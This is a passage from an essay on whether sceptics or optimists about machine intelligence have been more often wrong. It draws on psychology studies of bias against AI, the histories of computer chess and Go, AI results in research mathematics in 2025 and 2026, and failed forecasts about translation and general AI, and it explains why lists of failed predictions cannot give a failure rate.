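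Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a feeling that robots are blurring the line between humans and machines. In the second experiment, people who read about advanced robots reported this feeling more strongly, by a full point on a seven-point scale. But in the team's analysis, it accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in agency ratings (0.08 of 0.42 points). The rest could have come from what people learned about robots or from something nobody measured.

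The third experiment tried to change the feeling directly. Everyone read about progress in robotics. One group then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency similar to ours, which is in effect a behaviourist's conclusion. The other group read that behaviour was not enough because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different, which is in effect Block's conclusion. The second group gave agency slightly higher ratings. Since the two texts also made different claims about robots, this experiment can't distinguish the effect of threat from the effect of persuasion either.

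Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no drop because they asked about abilities that people have long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. This can only be part of the explanation, because Santoro and Monin's list of shared attributes also included logic, language and communication. The different scales seem at least as likely an explanation. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots.

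Other recent studies make it even harder to explain the reaction as simple self-defence. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that people who had seen a language model's answers thought more highly of their own minds but saw mental abilities as less unique to humans. People who were only defending human uniqueness would not have conceded this. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that autonomous machines can lower people's opinion of one another. Participants judged the machines to be less than human, and they judged actual people to be less human too. The effect was weaker for machines that, like a chess computer, seemed to have only cognitive ability.

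The clearest evidence of bias comes from judgements of art. *Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 60 students saw 80 paintings, all made with AI. Half were labelled "Created by AI" and half with the name of an invented human painter. A separate group had rated the two sets about equally without labels. With labels, the students rated the supposedly human paintings as more creative, beautiful and refined, and liked them better. The paper gives a Cohen's d of 0.63 for creativity. Another common measure for people who rate both sets divides the t statistic by the square root of the number of people. It gives 0.44, which is still a substantial bias.

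These students kept their standard for a good painting but applied it less generously when they thought a machine had done the work. In a later experiment, the bias was stronger among people who felt threatened by AI. It shrank when the team asked people to judge by objective scientific criteria instead of artistic ones. That may be why nobody could deny that Deep Blue had won, while its quiet bishop move in the second game looked brilliant to some people and suspicious or merely mechanical to others.

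None of these experiments directly tests whether people raise their standard for intelligence after a machine meets it. Researchers would have to ask people what performance they would accept as sufficient proof of intelligence, show them a machine that achieves it, and ask them again. The most useful participants would be those whose machine could also do many unrelated things, because they could not justify changing their minds by saying it was too narrow.

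## How well does the chess record predict other disputes about AI?

Chess may have suited machines unusually well, so it can't establish by itself that those who doubt machines turn out to be wrong, though people often cite it as evidence. Go and research mathematics are the closest later parallels, since sceptics in both fields made dated statements before machines succeeded. Optimists, by contrast, got the dates badly wrong for machine translation and in early predictions of general intelligence.

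### Go after Deep Blue

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Less than three months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study and a fan of Go. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he said, and perhaps longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

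Go programs faced two obstacles. The first was the number of possible moves, about 200 per turn compared with 35 in chess. The New York Times reported that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to search 14 plies for one move, even with pruning. The second was that programmers had no good function for evaluating a position, because all the stones are alike, there is no king to lose, and a single stone can turn a player's territory into a group of prisoners. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He had given his program some 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas.

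The speed problem alone did not justify a hundred-year estimate. Cutting a year and a half to the three minutes that Deep Blue usually took requires a computer about 263,000 times as fast, or 18 doublings in speed. At one doubling every two years, that takes 36 years, until 2033. Hut's forecast therefore makes sense only if evaluation was the harder obstacle and would stay unsolved for much longer.

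DeepMind's AlphaGo succeeded at Go by learning to judge positions, as AlphaZero later did in chess, though AlphaGo also trained on human games. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. The win over Lee came less than nineteen years after Hut suggested it could take a hundred.

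Fotland was right that brute force would not work, at least in the sense that AlphaGo did not rely on it. When the computer designer Danny Hillis suggested that Go might become the fruit fly for studying intuition, as chess had been for logic, ChessBase's *Forget chess* wrongly predicted that number-crunching would probably win first, as it had in chess. Anyone who used Deep Blue as a guide to Go would have correctly expected a machine to win, but would have been wrong about the method.

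The New York Times also wrote that a computer champion at Go would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Newell, Shaw and Simon had made nearly the same mistake about chess in 1958. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could hold a conversation. Hut gave only a date and did not say what a win would prove, so the only thing he had to withdraw was his forecast.

### Mathematicians in 2025 and 2026

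Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, often criticised inflated claims about AI. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 no model would write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those published in 2025 in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu risked $250 and Litt $750. At those stakes Litt would break even if he had a 25% chance of losing, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. But in the same discussion he said that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades, and he never said that machines couldn't do it.

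In July 2025, after models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and listed obstacles such as long-term planning and unclear rewards, though he allowed that some of them might soon disappear. The proof came sixteen months later. Litt had denied only that it was *clearly* coming, which was a fair description of the evidence at the time, but his estimate of a couple of decades was wrong.

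In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, in a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced ten more results, even though no model had yet written the paper the bet described.

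Litt told Be Giant that he had expected models to work in a more human way. He had assumed that a model able to write one paper for the Annals could write any of them, which he now thought was "definitely not true". He had also thought that models would need certain human skills, but they managed without them because they were so far ahead of people in other respects. Robert Hyatt made a similar mistake about chess in 1993, when he judged programs by the human knowledge they lacked.

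The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conceded more. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved problems like the seven Millennium Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The solution built on an approach by human mathematicians, and the people involved dispute who deserves the credit. A week after the announcement, Aaronson wrote that he had been wrong, and that he was keeping his 2006 standard and accepting what followed from it. He was relying on memory for what he would have said in 2006, but he had little reason to invent a view that embarrassed him.

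He also attacked a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted the latest achievement and then name another that would really impress them. He may well have met such people, but he didn't name any, a weakness his complaint shares with most complaints about moved goalposts in chess.

Other mathematicians accepted the results but objected to what AI companies were doing. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the declaration, which Tao also signed. The medallists agreed that language models could now solve major problems in many fields, but said companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. The Association for Human Mathematics objected more bluntly after OpenAI released hundreds of solutions in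 October. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), its statement included the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

Terence Tao, one of the medallists, did propose a different standard for mathematical work. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) describes problem solving as a proxy for more valuable goals, one that worked well while proofs were scarce but works badly now that machines can supply them in bulk. Tao had raised the issue in August, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he asked readers to assume that machines would become able to do research and to consider what research was for. That essay still came after the unit distance result, so its timing alone doesn't rule out that he was reacting to machines. But *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) traces the idea to 1994, when William Thurston,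 another Fields medallist, argued that mathematicians produce understanding and not just theorems.

An announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis made that idea even harder to defend. The hypothesis describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reported that the proof had passed the checks by the next day, and that mathematicians had run it independently and with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read. According to Romero (2026),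 in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it exceeded 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already discussed the comparison with chess that September in *After Math* (2026), where they quoted Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in the Navier–Stokes work, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". After the Riemann result, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone, they wrote, but nobody can follow 17 million lines.

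They were openly asking for a new ideal of proof. Their reason would apply equally to a person who produced 17 million unreadable lines, so it doesn't depend on a machine having succeeded. Philosophers made a similar objection to the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a computer to check many cases. But "empty" is too strong. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and those results now hold whether or not anybody understands why it is true.

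Yates wrote that AI had overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That gives mathematics roughly the place that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave chess, and it raises the same question of what else the system can do. Unlike Deep Blue, the models that solve mathematical problems also write programs and hold conversations, so a critic can't dismiss them as narrow.

New tests now last much less time. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the revised test and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where leading models had scored below 1% in March. A sceptic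 who named Go as the next test in 1997 would have waited almost nineteen years for a machine to master it, compared with about a year or less for either of these tests.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists also have a long record of predictions about AI. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and traced many of the best-known ones to their original sources. The table combines some of his examples with two well-known forecasts about translation and mathematics.

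| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Latest date it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Léon Dostert, a linguist | 1954 | Machine translation in important fields, perhaps within three to five years | 1959 |
| I. J. Good, a mathematician | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1989 |
| Herbert Gelernter, a computer scientist | 1960 | Interesting theorems in number theory within three years | 1963 |
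| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher | 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 2004 |

All of these predictions missed their dates. Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, set an even tighter deadline for important theorems in number theory than Simon and Newell had set for their theorem in 1957. Machines are now proving such theorems, about sixty years later than he expected. The generation Minsky had allowed ended at about the time of Deep Blue's win, when the most famous machine in the world could only play chess. Good moved his date back, from 16 years away in 1962 to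 24 years away in 1970.

Dostert made his forecast after a demonstration in which an IBM computer translated some sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Extending the system to ordinary text required much more than adding words, because the right translation of a word often depends on what the passage is about. In 1966 a government advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then stopped funding the work.

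Mortimer Taube, a sceptic who denied that machines could play chess, was also wrong about translation. He argued in a 1961 book that translation needs intuition, because the elements of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. Computers now translate well enough for millions of people to rely on them, so at least one of his premises is false. Claude Shannon's prediction came closest to what happened. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the results so far mediocre and said that first-rate translation would require "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning". He thought this was a formidable step that might take some time, but set no deadline.

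Some notorious forecasts are less damaging than they look. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers complained of imaginary quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon's forecast of 1960 was real, but he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. He meant that machines would be able to do this work, but he did not expect employers to hand all of it over. Machines still could not do it by 1980.

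### Why lists of failures cannot give a rate

Lists of failed predictions do not show how often sceptics or optimists are wrong, because they include only the failures. Such a list is easy to compile for sceptics from chess, Go and mathematics, or for optimists from the table above.

Suppose sceptics have made 200 claims that machines will never do something, and 20 have proved false. Suppose optimists have made 100 forecasts with deadlines, and 60 have missed. A writer who lists the fifteen most embarrassing failures from each group will make the groups look equally bad, although their failure rates are 10% and 60%. The lists could look the same if the rates were reversed.

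No date arrives on which a claim of "never" comes true, a further problem that Richard Bellman's joke about negative predictions hinted at in 1958. Every *settled* claim of this kind is therefore a failure, and would be even if 99% of all such claims were correct. The chess denials have this problem too. Machines refuted most of them, but the people who collected them were usually looking for mistakes about a game that machines had already won.

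Several sceptical predictions that gave a date were correct. Hans Berliner was right to laugh at the idea of a computer champion by 1967, and David Levy won his bets of 1968 and 1979. Lists of bad predictions omit these because they were right. The 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and chess players is more useful than any such list, because Levy and Newborn chose whom to ask before anyone knew the answer.

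News of AI successes suffers from the same selection. Tao pointed out in his 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and the Manchester mathematician Thomas Bloom described the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" and counted failures as well as successes. Bloom picked 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems tried all of them on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other systems solved none.

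First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, got a much higher figure from the same model in October. Its ten problems already had human solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and an academic team's system built on it solved nine for $1,888. The two results are compatible because a problem that somebody has solved in 12 pages is usually easier than one that nobody has solved. Citing only the 3% to support scepticism, or only the nine out of ten to support enthusiasm, is therefore selective.

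### What the systematic collections found

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. They found that the experts contradicted one another and that the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

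That is a good reason to distrust confident dates for human-level AI. We can learn much less from it about sceptics, because people who think a machine will never succeed don't predict a date. Many of the forecasts also couldn't be scored yet, because their deadlines were still years away.

Muehlhauser found that a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, was not very diverse. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He gives the rest as 29, probably a misprint for 19, since the total is 65. Contractors for an organisation with ties to the futurists compiled the original collection, and they may have found mostly forecasts that circulated among people they knew. Muehlhauser had come across several others that they missed.

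The collection also has little from the years when enthusiasm had cooled, with only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have been less inclined to write one down. Shannon was one of the few who expressed doubts, remarking in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". His colleague John Pierce had asked "how long do we have to wait?" at a 1961 panel, after Minsky offered to bet on what an existing computer could do with the right program.

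Muehlhauser's own review has weaknesses, most of which he admits. He read or skimmed several histories but did not search systematically, and he gave up on Taube's book after four chapters. He also tried to work out in 2016 whom he would have believed in 1965, which is hard to do fairly when you know what happened next. His conclusion that Hubert Dreyfus's early criticisms were largely correct depends partly on reading "digital computer" in the RAND paper as a computer programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, much of what Dreyfus wrote about language holds up, but his claim about chess does not, because Deep Blue's designers still set most of its evaluation by hand.

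The best evidence in the review is a 1972 survey, because its organisers recorded everyone's answer. They asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Up to 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

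Few people would say that such a computer existed by 2022, so about six in ten of these specialists were too optimistic. The largest group gave the most cautious answer, which is the only one that could still be right. The survey does not show how many of that group meant "never", but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists have usually underestimated machines. Their errors depended on the question. They were generally too optimistic about human-level intelligence, while the average answer in the 1989 chess survey was eight years too late.

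### What chess had in its favour

Chess has exact rules and a clear result. A program can play as many practice games as the available computing power allows, and from the 1970s on, faster computers reliably made chess programs stronger. The other cases share these advantages to different degrees.

| Feature | Chess | Go | Research mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, for formal proofs | No |
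| Clear result | Yes | Yes | Yes, once somebody has stated the problem | No, people have to judge |
| Unlimited practice | Yes | Yes | Largely, because a computer can check each attempt | No, it depends on human translations |
| Gains from faster hardware | Steady from the 1970s | Small in 1997, large once programs could learn | Large by 2026 | Small in 1966, large later |

In 1997, Go had three of the four features. It lacked the gain from hardware, but only because programmers had no way to score a position. The New York Times described that obstacle correctly, but it turned out to be a limitation of the programs people knew how to write rather than of the game itself.

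Mathematics looked very different from a board game because nobody can list the legal moves in an ordinary argument between mathematicians. Lean changed that by letting a computer check every step. Tao gives three reasons why mathematics suited AI: people agree on what counts as a correct proof, the work needs no physical experiments, and a large literature exists in digital form. The first two are similar to the advantages of chess. Money for computing also helped, and Aaronson estimates that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution cost $15 million or more. But in mathematics these advantages apply only to solving stated problems. There is no agreed answer to which problems are worth solving, and Tao wants his colleagues to place more value on choosing them.

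Machines learned to translate even though translation had none of the four features in 1966 and still lacks the first three. They needed enormous collections of text that people had already written and translated, and computers fast enough to learn from them. So machines may take longer to master a task without exact rules, but the lack of rules is no reason to predict that they never will. The early forecasts of general intelligence fit this pattern, because they covered every task, including the many that had no rules, no agreed result and almost no data.

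Four cases are a small sample, and it is easy to pick out the features of chess that mattered after machines have won. A better test is a task that people chose before they knew the outcome, such as robot soccer, which researchers adopted as a goal to follow chess. Soccer has exact rules and a clear result, but robots practise slowly in the real world, fall over and break. If the features matter as much as they seem to, soccer should take longer than Go, and so far it has.
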